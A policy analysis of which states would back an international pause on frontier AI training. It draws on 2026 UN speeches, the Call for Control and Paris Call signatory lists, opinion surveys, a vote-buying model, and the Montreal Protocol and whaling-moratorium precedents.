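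Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every state to have the chance to shape the rules on AI. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in them, and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. We can't tell from these requests how either government would use a vote, but Mottley gave a hint in November, when Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. An interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a switch would let Barbados stop using a model, but would not stop anyone from training it. Still, Mottley accepts that a government may need to withhold a system its citizens find useful.

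Indonesia is harder to place, because the positions it has stated have little to do with frontier training. Its priorities for the week were resolving conflicts, reforming the UN and strengthening the voice of the Global South (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia puts peace, UN reform, Global South at center of UNGA agenda*). Its digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, called for urgent global safeguards to protect children from AI (Antara News, 2026, *At UN forum, Indonesia advocates for child rights in the AI era*). Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide, a concern more about access than pace.

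Sharma and Munga's survey of national strategies helps explain why so few of these speeches mention training runs. They find that AI strategies across the Global South converge on economic development and economic security, where security means owning more of the inputs and depending less on foreign suppliers. Many of these governments concentrate on "applied AI" in farming, health, education and public services. For example, South Africa's InkubaLM is a deliberately compact model for languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. A pause at the frontier would not interrupt this work, but it would delay better foreign models and might preserve the lead of the countries that already have them. Those are real drawbacks, but smaller than what a state with a frontier training run under way would lose.

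### The founders by the same test

President Trump took a harder line than any of these governments except perhaps Argentina. He told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" international control of AI, calling such control a globalist scheme, and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Xinhua notes that he also promised to watch AI closely and to lead in it safely and responsibly. At the Security Council the next day, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

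Trump was objecting to international control, so he might object less to a slowdown that Washington ran itself, and his government had forced a company to suspend two models in June. But Borenstein reports that Trump said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He evidently doubts the danger itself, which gives his government little reason to support a pause, whoever runs it.

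The other likely founders sound much like the newcomers. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry, which is close to Jaishankar's position. He added that France intends to take part in the race to develop frontier models. Macron also wanted the capacity to audit models and more cooperation in sensitive areas such as defence, so he combined the two aims more explicitly than Jaishankar did. But if India's speech makes it a development-first state, France's speech nearly does the same for France. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI could deepen inequality and proposed a global hub to spread the benefits, which is similar to the Bangladeshi prime minister's request for technology transfer and affordable access.

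Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles for generative AI, and Britain promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Both want common rules, but neither asked for a pause. Even the company heads who had backed slowing down asked the Security Council for less than a pause. Aguirre (2026) records in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

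### Three declarations and who signed them

Three joint texts appeared within two months. They show what a government will accept alongside others, whereas in a speech it can choose its subject.

The first came from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, whose leaders met in New Delhi just before the UN debate. In their declaration, the leaders called for access to AI, safety, security and international cooperation, particularly for the Global South, and promised digital skills and a workforce ready for the future. The declaration recognised the risks of AI but "offered no restraint on frontier development", according to MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. MK complains that the declaration listed safety as one item alongside innovation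 and growth.

At the same summit, Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. Anyone can download and run an open model, and its developer can't recall it afterwards. China's proposal therefore conflicts more obviously with withholding a system than with pausing training. A country that favours shared governance at the Security Council could still resist withholding a joint project's finished model.

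The BRICS text is weaker evidence than it seems that development-first states don't want restraint. Officials usually negotiate such declarations well before the leaders arrive, and Amodei's essay had appeared only two days before MK's column, so the leaders had almost no time to react to it. Within ten days, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, had also signed a text that was mainly about the dangers of frontier AI.

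The second text was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September. Finland and Norway led it. The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

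The signatories represent 20 countries, although Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, counts 22. The list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the European Commission's president. Seven of the countries are outside Europe and the usual circle of US allies, or on the edge of that group: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa and the prime minister of Singapore signed for their countries, and foreign ministers signed for the other three.

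The third text was the Paris Call of 9 November, available as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and, with its signatories, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and agreed to work with developers on a common evaluation framework.

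The table shows where the states discussed here stood when the Call for Control and the Paris Call were launched.

| Signed at launch | Europe, North America's two largest economies, Australia, Japan and South Korea | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Bahrain |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Spain | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
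| Paris Call only | France, Japan, United Kingdom | Sierra Leone |
| Neither | South Korea, United States | Argentina, Bangladesh, Barbados, Brazil, China, DR Congo, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan |

These lists have probably changed, because the Call for Control stayed open to other leaders. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government as supporters of the Paris Call, twice as many as at the launch, along with 11 AI leaders. allAfrica reports his totals but doesn't name the additions, so a state in the bottom row may now belong in a higher one.

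### Why a signature is weaker evidence than a vote

Signing the Call for Control did not commit a government to pause anything. Most signatories have no frontier developer at home, and the testing requirement applies mainly to American and Chinese companies. Kenya gives up nothing if OpenAI has to wait for an evaluator, but if Kenya had paid into a joint project, the same wait would delay a system it partly owned.

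Two governments can both want independent evaluators to examine a model and then disagree about whether the findings justify a six-month delay. The proposed institution would convene states when a system crossed a capability threshold, but the text doesn't specify what they would do next. Similarly, installing one of the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call lets a company stop a training run but doesn't oblige it to.

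Aguirre welcomes the calls for pacing but wants every country to go further. He wants them to require licences before AI is developed and before it is released, hold companies and their executives liable, exclude unsafe companies from national markets, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. A state could sign everything on offer in autumn 2026 and still reject all of these measures.

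Governments could also sign without choosing between safety and access, whereas a vote to pause would force that choice whenever the two conflicted. The Call for Control asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access", and the first sentence of the Paris Call praises both safe AI and widely available AI. The Bridgetown summit also combined the two aims. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Mottley said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and they also proposed regional pools of computing power.

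The lists are weak evidence of which governments would favour a pause. Suppose that half of all governments would vote for one, and that 15% of those signed the Call for Control, compared with 10% of the rest. That would give about 24 signatories among the UN's 193 members, close to the real number. A signature would then raise the chance that a government favours a pause from 50% to 60%, while the lack of one would lower it to 49%. These percentages are invented, but when only a small share of governments sign, not signing is very weak evidence of a government's position. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were missing from the first list and signed the second seven weeks later. Barbados signed neither at the launch, but it hosted a summit on AI safety two weeks after the Paris Call.

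The American absence is more informative because the president explained his position the day after the Call for Control came out. The case for counting a government as an opponent is much stronger when a speech and a missing signature both support it, as they also do for Argentina.

### Public opinion

People who call the developing world optimistic about AI usually cite surveys, and the difference from developed countries is large when the question is about AI products. In spring 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* highlights the extremes: 83% agreed in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

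Part of that difference comes from who takes the survey. Ipsos interviews mostly online, and warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Türkiye are more urban, more educated or richer than the population. Such people are more likely to use AI at work and to gain from it. The Indonesian figure therefore describes connected city-dwellers better than farmers, and the true national figure may be lower.

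The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, avoids much of this problem by interviewing people face to face in countries such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Its *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Across those countries, a median of 34% were mostly concerned, 16% were mostly excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. In the United States, 50% were mostly concerned, among the highest shares in the survey. But only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, against roughly half of Americans. Many people in the poorer countries may therefore hold weak opinions about AI, which a serious accident could change quickly.

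The surveys are less clear on whether people who like AI products oppose limits on frontier AI. For individuals, the best evidence is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Across the whole sample, 83% expected a wide range of benefits and 70% thought AI needed regulation, so at least 53% must have held both views. However, regulation can mean many things, and someone who wants labels on AI-generated images may have no opinion about training runs.

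Comparing countries gives a mixed result. None of the three countries whose publics were most enthusiastic in the Ipsos survey signed either text at launch, while two of the three least enthusiastic, Canada and the Netherlands, signed both. This fits the idea that optimism makes governments less cautious. But the other country in the bottom three is the United States, whose government is the most hostile to international limits, which shows that a government's position can be far from its public's. China has the most enthusiastic public, yet its government calls for shared governance. Six countries at the ends of a ranking can't settle the question.

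The Future of Life Institute came closer to the question when it polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Of those polled, 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, but the margin is wide. The Ipsos, Pew and Melbourne surveys included no equivalent question for Indians, Nigerians or Brazilians. The Ipsos figures are a poor substitute, because people can like a translation app and still not want anyone to build a system that outperforms all human beings.

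All this fieldwork also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the company heads' call for a slowdown. Public opinion may also restrain a government less where people trust it to handle AI. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. If that trust lasts, the Indian and Indonesian governments would be fairly free to vote for or against a pause.

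### The most reluctant member of each coalition

A new member with a veto matters only if its views lie outside the founders' range, so the useful comparison is between prospective members and the founder least willing to slow AI. How they compare depends on which coalition builds the project.

If the United States led a project drawn from Pax Silica, it would be the founder least willing to slow down. India and the Emirates are both members of Pax Silica, and neither government said anything in September as hostile to limits as Trump's speech, so admitting them would change little while the United States holds that position. They might complicate a wider bargain, since a state that wants both its own models and access to the project's best system wants a combination that no founder has asked for.

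This would change if an American government wanted a pause. India could then be the most reluctant member, since it emphasises national models and was absent from both lists at launch. So could South Korea, a founding signatory of Pax Silica that was also absent from both. The Emirates look somewhat more willing on paper, but they have ambitious plans for data centres, and a long pause would leave expensive machines underused. The worry that newcomers would resist a slowdown is therefore most realistic if the main founder becomes cautious.

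A partnership of mid-sized economies without the United States would start from a more cautious position. Its founders could be Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Seven of these eight signed at least one of the two texts at launch. Of the nine possible newcomers whose speeches appear above (Argentina, Barbados, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye), only South Africa and Türkiye did. On this crude measure, the newcomers would make the partnership less inclined to slow down. But Barbados and Brazil, which signed neither text at launch, asked for stricter rules in their speeches, so the count overstates the difference.

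The founder of that partnership least willing to slow AI might be France, which says it intends to compete at the frontier, or South Korea. India would probably be about as willing as France. Argentina would be much less willing than any founder, and Nigeria might be too, depending on how literally one takes "paranoia". It would therefore make sense for this partnership to consider candidates one by one, since excluding the whole Global South to keep out Argentina would also exclude South Africa, which has signed a call for mandatory testing.

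In a deal among all the major powers, the United States would again be the obvious obstacle, joined by Argentina if it were included. China is the hardest member to rank. It spoke in favour of shared governance when the United States was certain to refuse, so it risked little by doing so, and it was promoting open models at the same time. China might be more willing than the United States to sign a limit on training but less willing to withhold a finished system from its partners.

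A coalition of only the countries that signed the Call for Control would have no founder openly opposed to restraint. Its most reluctant members would probably be the United Arab Emirates or Singapore, which also belong to Pax Silica and so have a direct interest in the supply chain for frontier AI. But the coalition would not include the United States or China, and so would leave out most of the training that a slowdown is meant to limit.

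These rankings describe the governments of 2026. Milei's opposition to regulation and Trump's dismissal of the danger are personal convictions that a successor could abandon. India's insistence on its own models and Nigeria's demand for equal standing are more likely to survive a change of government. When deciding whom to admit, a founder that expects its project to last a decade should give such lasting positions more weight than a single speech.

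## Can payments, access and exemptions win support for a slowdown?

Payments could win over a government that opposes a pause because of its cost, but probably not one that objects to limits in principle, as Argentina's does. The size of the payments needed depends on how much a state without frontier AI would lose from a pause. On some assumptions, such a state would gain from a pause even without payment.

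### What a state without frontier AI loses and gains

A pause delays the benefits of better models, such as new medicines or cheaper teaching. Whether it also preserves the leaders' advantage depends on the kind of limit. If every project has to stop where it is, the gaps between them remain, but if the rule caps the size of any training run, states below the cap can keep building until they reach it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a cap in a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and accept that the United States would give up its lead.

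A pause also postpones harms. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect the Global South to suffer disproportionately from these harms in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Companies that sent telemarketing and IT work to poorer countries could automate it and bring it home, and better robots might later let them do the same with factory work. Abungu and colleagues also foresee more destructive wars, longer-lasting dictatorships and a chance that AI with the wrong goals causes enormous loss of life.

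*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two rival powers that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, the loser gets a smaller benefit that spills over from the winner, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The model has no third state, but suppose we add an outsider that would get a spill-over benefit of 0.3 and lose 1 in a catastrophe. The race is then worth 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 1, or about 0.1, to the outsider. If a pause removed the risk, the outsider would get the full 0.3, minus whatever it lost by waiting. It should therefore accept any delay that reduces its benefit by less than about 0.2, which is two thirds of what it hopes to gain from AI.

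But if an outsider's government thinks the risk is 1%, it should give up only about 4% of the benefit to avoid it. An outsider would get a small share of the benefit but suffer the full disaster, so it has a stronger interest in caution than the racers do, provided it believes the risk is real. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly concludes that most middle powers would be better off if nobody built superintelligence. A state that still hopes to compete has different incentives. Roussel and colleagues find that a laggard may keep racing while the leader pauses if it sees a chance to overtake and doesn't fear the result enough to stop.

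Governments have mostly asked for access. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (South Centre, 2026) describes the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, which 92 countries had signed by March. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven themes, and most of the others concern resources, skills, science and growth. At the same summit, António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. A founder could start by offering these kinds of support in exchange for votes.

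### Stopping training or limiting use

Most of these benefits don't require a new frontier model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people almost certainly won't need to build their own systems to gain from AI. The barriers it describes are connectivity and price. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. A pause in frontier training wouldn't affect internet access, and existing models would remain available.

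A pause in training should harm a development-first state less than a limit on using models that already exist. Withholding a system that is ready to deploy is harder to win support for, because people could have used it that month. A pause also has limited benefits for these states. If existing models can already do call-centre work, stopping the next training run won't save those jobs.

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, members could continue to use current AI, but nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits are low enough to affect countries far from the frontier. If the 18,000 chips in India's public pool all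 matched the H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in under two days.

A government that wants national models would therefore lose much more from this treaty than one that wants good software for its clinics. Exemptions can narrow the difference. The *Summary* of the treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the treaty's drafters work, says the monitoring body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow medical or safety purposes. Such an exemption does little to weaken the pause, because a model that reads X-rays is not a step towards superintelligence. An exemption for general-purpose national models would please India more, but it could allow much of what the treaty aims to stop.

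### How to buy a vote

Suppose a state values a year's pause at −3, compared with 0 if work continues. The founders offer it access to their models, worth 4, if it votes for the pause and the pause passes. The pause is now worth +1 to that state, so it votes yes.

The offer works only if the state would not get the access anyway. If the founders were going to share the models as aid, or sell them cheaply, the state would weigh 4 without a pause against 1 with a pause, and vote no. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly. A fast spread would be good for poor countries but would leave the founders with less to offer in exchange for votes to pause.

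The price also depends on the voting rule. In the earlier example of a project growing from ten states to twenty, a pause had eleven supporters and needed fourteen. If all nine opponents value the delay at −3, the founders can win over three of them by paying a little over 9 in total, and the nine have to compete to be among those three. Under consensus, the founders must pay all nine, which takes at least 27, and any of them can hold out for more. If the pause is worth 40 to its supporters and the other eight opponents settle for a little over 3 each, the last could demand almost 13 on top of the 3 that offsets its loss.

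The bargain can fail because the state doesn't believe the promise. With a 70% chance that the access arrives, the offer is worth 2.8, which no longer makes up for the loss of 3. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Europe's sudden loss of access to Mythos is a more direct reason for doubt. A state that planned around such a system and then lost it could end up worse off than if it had never had it.

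Founders could make the promise more credible by giving something they can't take back, such as chips or a model that the recipient runs on its own machines. But then they can't punish a recipient that accepts the offer and breaks the pause, and the chips would help it do so. Access through a company's servers is easy to cut off, which makes it harder for the recipient to trust. Money falls between the two. The founders also can't offer the system they have agreed to withhold.

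Demands may also rise if members have to renew the pause every year, because a state that sold its vote once can ask for more the next time. States that would have supported the pause for nothing also have a reason to pretend otherwise. A fund with a fixed budget and published rules would limit these problems better than separate deals, but it would need a source of money. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests auctioning permits for computing power and spending some of the revenue on testing and auditing in countries that lack them. A pause would be hard to fund this way because it would reduce sales of permits for the largest training runs just when the payments fell due.

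Finally, the payments may end when the pause does. Suppose our state pauses its national model, receives access worth 4, and loses that access when training resumes. If restarting its own programme sets it back by 2, the whole deal is worth −1 to it, and a government that foresees this will refuse. Payments that stop with the pause also give the recipient a reason to prolong it and the donors a reason to cut it short. Granting access for a fixed term that outlasts the pause, on condition that the state complied throughout, would avoid both problems, but the donors would have to provide more.

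### The Montreal Protocol

Governments made a similar bargain under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement that limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries used small amounts of these chemicals, but their use was growing, and one estimate projected that China and India would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. Developing countries hadn't caused the problem, and it ranked fairly low among their concerns, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000).

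The Protocol's first offer to developing countries was a ten-year delay before the limits applied, for those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. It also threatened that members would stop trading the chemicals with non-members. This put pressure on countries that imported CFCs, but China and India could make their own and might have supplied a rival bloc. Before the members met in London in June 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

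*The London Amendment* (1990), published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), added payments to the members' agreement. Richer members must pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the agreed extra costs of compliance, and must pass on substitute technologies on fair terms. To make these commitments credible, the amendment says that poorer members' capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology. If a member can't comply because too little has arrived, it can notify the others, who can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

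Some of the money depended on which countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Britain offered at least $9 million over three years, and $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Seventeen countries joined in roughly the following year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China was among the first large producers to join after the London meeting, and India followed in 1992.

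DeSombre gives the Fund most of the credit. The sequence supports her, since delay and trade threats had failed to attract the two countries, and they joined soon after money was added. The evidence of ozone damage had also become stronger by then, so the Fund may not explain everything. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the guidelines for technology transfer.

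London also changed who could tighten the rules. Members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already under control by an "adjustment", which needs a two-thirds vote and binds all members, including those who voted against it, six months after formal notice. At first the two thirds had to account for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the large users. Since London they have had to include a majority of the developing members and a majority of the others, so either group can block an adjustment but no single state can.

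The members used this power to tighten the original Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, into a complete phase-out by 1996. This is an encouraging precedent for a joint AGI project, because members with very different interests agreed in advance that a vote could tighten the rules for all of them.

The bargain also rewarded delay. Developing countries could use more of the chemicals during the ten-year grace period, and they expected the Fund to pay for the switch afterward. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one plant that made halons (fire-extinguishing gases) while it was building others. The Fund's committee stopped paying for such projects, but by 1999 China made 90% of the world's halons. That year Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out without more money.

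Such demands continued. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, by 2030, and the deal included idle factory capacity, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). Although the payments had been open to abuse, they had worked. By then, HCFCs were the last ozone-depleting chemicals the Protocol still had to eliminate.

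In Kigali in October 2016, the members extended the Protocol to HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The amendment, published in the Government of Canada's *Amendement au Protocole de Montreal* (2016), gives different countries different timetables:

| Group | First step | Final cut from its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China, Brazil and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
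| India, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and seven others | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

India and the United Arab Emirates accepted a deep cut once they could make it a decade later than the rich countries. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* lists China and India as supporters of the amendment.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A joint project could copy the Fund more easily than the timetables. Ozone damage depends on the total amount of chemicals in the atmosphere, and poor countries at first added little to it, so giving them ten extra years did limited harm. But a single exempt state that trained one dangerous system could cause the whole disaster a pause was meant to prevent. In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called for "common but differentiated responsibilities" in AI (*Joint statement issued by the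 Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026), which is the principle behind schedules like Kigali's. A joint project could reasonably use that principle to decide who pays for inspections, or how soon a small developer has to report its training runs, but it's a poor way to decide who may train the most dangerous models.

DeSombre shows that substitutes for CFCs were not ready in advance, although people often assume that they were and that this made CFCs easy to give up. DuPont, the main manufacturer, had stopped looking for most substitutes in the early 1980s and started again only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. By 1988 it was announcing replacements for some uses, because the limits had created a market for them. A pause might similarly create demand for safer ways to build AI that few companies would pay for today.

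But a new refrigerant only has to keep food cold. A substitute for frontier AI would have to match it in science, business and war while being safe, and nobody knows how long developing one would take. Existing models can replace some of what a state would lose during a pause, but not a lead over a rival, so no fund could easily compensate a state that wants such a lead.

The costs are also harder to measure. The Fund could estimate the price of converting a factory, but the growth a country would lose in a year without better AI is guesswork, so every recipient could exaggerate its losses. A single successful evasion might also end a pause, whereas the ozone layer could tolerate some cheating. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market, and still judged that smuggling was no long-term threat to the Protocol.

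### Offers to vote the other way

States and companies that dislike a pause can make offers too, and they may not have to offer as much, because the founders must make up for a state's loss from the delay before they can offer it any gain. The state in the earlier example values a delay at −3 and would gain 1 overall by accepting access worth 4. If someone offers it chips worth 2 to vote no, it will take them. Opponents may also be able to use a threat without giving anything up. If the state depends on imported chips, the supplier can hint that the next shipment is in doubt, and if the hint works, it never has to cancel the order.

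Some of the arrangements needed to offer access in return for support exist. According to Schoemaker (2026), membership of the Pax Silica coalition depends on geopolitical alignment, and the coalition already decides who may buy computing power. In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched a rival body for AI cooperation, aimed explicitly at the Global South. Dennis and colleagues had earlier warned that powerful states could use AI sharing to coerce weaker ones.

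No joint project has voted on a pause, so we can only infer that anyone would use these ties to defeat one, although critics have long alleged that aid bought votes on whaling. There is also some evidence against this inference. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates all belong to Pax Silica, and all three signed the Call for Control in September 2026 despite Washington's hostility to international limits. But a binding vote to stop an American training run would put far more pressure on them.

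Investment can also change how a member votes, even if nobody asks for its vote in return. A country that hosts a large data centre for training earns less when training stops, so its loss from a delay might grow from 3 to 6, and access worth 4 would no longer make up for it. A training pause would hurt the country less if the data centre mostly ran existing models for customers. Founders who expect to want a pause would therefore do better to offer new members this second kind of data centre.

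The states receiving these offers can improve their position by bargaining together. In November 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, set up an Africa AI Council to pool resources and negotiate as a single market. Schoemaker sees this as a way for its members to avoid choosing a patron, but notes that most of the $60 billion announced for the Africa AI Fund behind it has not been disbursed. If the money arrived, a chip supplier would find it harder to threaten an African bloc, and the founders would have to offer the bloc more in return for supporting a pause.

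## What happened when bodies that vote by majority took in new members?

Governments have argued for decades over whether to suspend whaling and deep-sea mining, in two bodies where a large majority can decide. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to halt commercial whaling in 1982, after many states without whaling fleets had joined. Whaling governments then recruited other states to join on their side. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Nearly every country already belongs to it, and a growing minority wants a pause on mining, which hasn't started yet.

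### How new members passed the whaling ban

The IWC dates from 1946 and started as a "whaler's club" of 14 nations, as a campaigner puts it in Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). Its founding convention, which GovInfo reproduces, requires a simple majority of votes cast for most decisions and three quarters for changes to catch limits, not counting abstentions.

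A government that loses such a vote can still opt out. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1996), a change takes effect after 90 days unless a government objects, and it doesn't apply to a government that maintains its objection. In 1971 Japan and the Soviet Union objected to an amendment, which then came into force for every other member, according to the United Nations Treaty Series.

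The first attempts to ban commercial whaling showed how much membership mattered. In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm voted 52 to zero for a ten-year moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary*. When the United States proposed the moratorium to the International Whaling Commission (IWC) a few weeks later, four members voted for it, six voted against and four abstained. Similar proposals in 1973 and 1974 also fell short of the required three-quarters majority.

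Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* describes how countries that had never hunted whales began joining the commission in 1979. On 23 July 1982, the commission voted to ban commercial whaling (EBSCO, *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). Twenty-five members voted for the ban, seven voted against and five abstained, according to a US Congress hearing (1982). The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. It set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, which gave whalers three more years.

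About sixteen of the 25 supporters had joined since the start of 1979, but only one of the seven opponents had. Without the newcomers, the vote would have been roughly nine to six, or 60%, and the whaling ban would have failed. Many of the newcomers who supported it were developing countries, including Belize, Egypt, India, Kenya, Senegal and the Seychelles. The vote is the best historical example of wider membership making a pause possible, although most of the newcomers had no whaling industry to give up.

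Campaigners recruited some of the new members. Francisco Palacio, a former consultant to Greenpeace, later said that he and others had sought out poor and newly independent states, such as Antigua and St Lucia, and drafted their membership papers. Greenpeace says only that the new members were concerned for the future of the great whales. Both accounts can be true, since campaigners may have recruited governments that cared about whales, but the new members were not a random sample of the world's governments.

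### Recruitment by the other side

Antigua and Barbuda joined the International Whaling Commission in the week of the 1982 vote to ban commercial whaling, and supported the ban. It later changed sides, and *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026) describes it as a consistent supporter of Japan's efforts to end the moratorium. The campaigners who brought such states in had no way to make them keep supporting the ban.

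By 2002 the pro-whaling and anti-whaling camps in the International Whaling Commission (IWC) were close in size. Iceland had left the IWC and wanted to return without accepting its moratorium on commercial whaling. Members voted 25 to 20 against this, and rejected Japan's request for secret ballots by 25 to 19, according to The Independent. Iceland's vote would have brought the pro-whaling side near a simple majority, which could change procedures but not end the ban. Britain's fisheries minister, Elliot Morley, said that more small countries supporting Japan had joined, Just Food reported. Iceland rejoined later that year, with a reservation that exempted it from the ban.

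Opponents accused Japan of buying these votes with aid, and Japan denied it. But Atherton Martin, Dominica's environment minister, resigned in 2000 over his government's vote with Japan against a whale sanctuary, and blamed Japanese aid for the vote. A year later Masayuki Komatsu of Japan's fisheries agency told Australian television that diplomacy and development aid were his country's main tools for winning support on whaling. Morley mentioned the sudden interest of landlocked Mongolia.

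None of this proves that any particular payment bought a vote. Japan had other reasons to fund fishing ports in island states, and governments that depend on fishing may dislike bans on hunting sea animals anyway. But the gap between Antigua's government and its public makes outside influence more plausible. Gilkes, a conservationist who argues against the government's position, reports that about two thirds of Antiguans opposed commercial whaling in a June 2026 survey, and that officials defending the position have cited the government's long relationship with Japan.

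The International Whaling Commission (IWC) grew from about 40 members in 2000 to 70 by June 2006, when it met in St Kitts. At that meeting, Japan and its allies won a vote of 33 to 32, with one abstention, to adopt a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Lifting the moratorium would have required three-quarters of the votes cast, or 49 of 65, so the declaration changed no catch limits.

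### Why the ban survived

The 1982 decision set catch limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter", with a review due by 1990. Once it took effect, whaling was banned by default, and anyone who wanted to restart it needed three quarters of the votes, the same threshold that had helped to delay the ban for a decade. If the members had adopted a pause that lapsed unless three quarters renewed it, the 32 governments that opposed the St Kitts declaration would have had too few votes to renew it.

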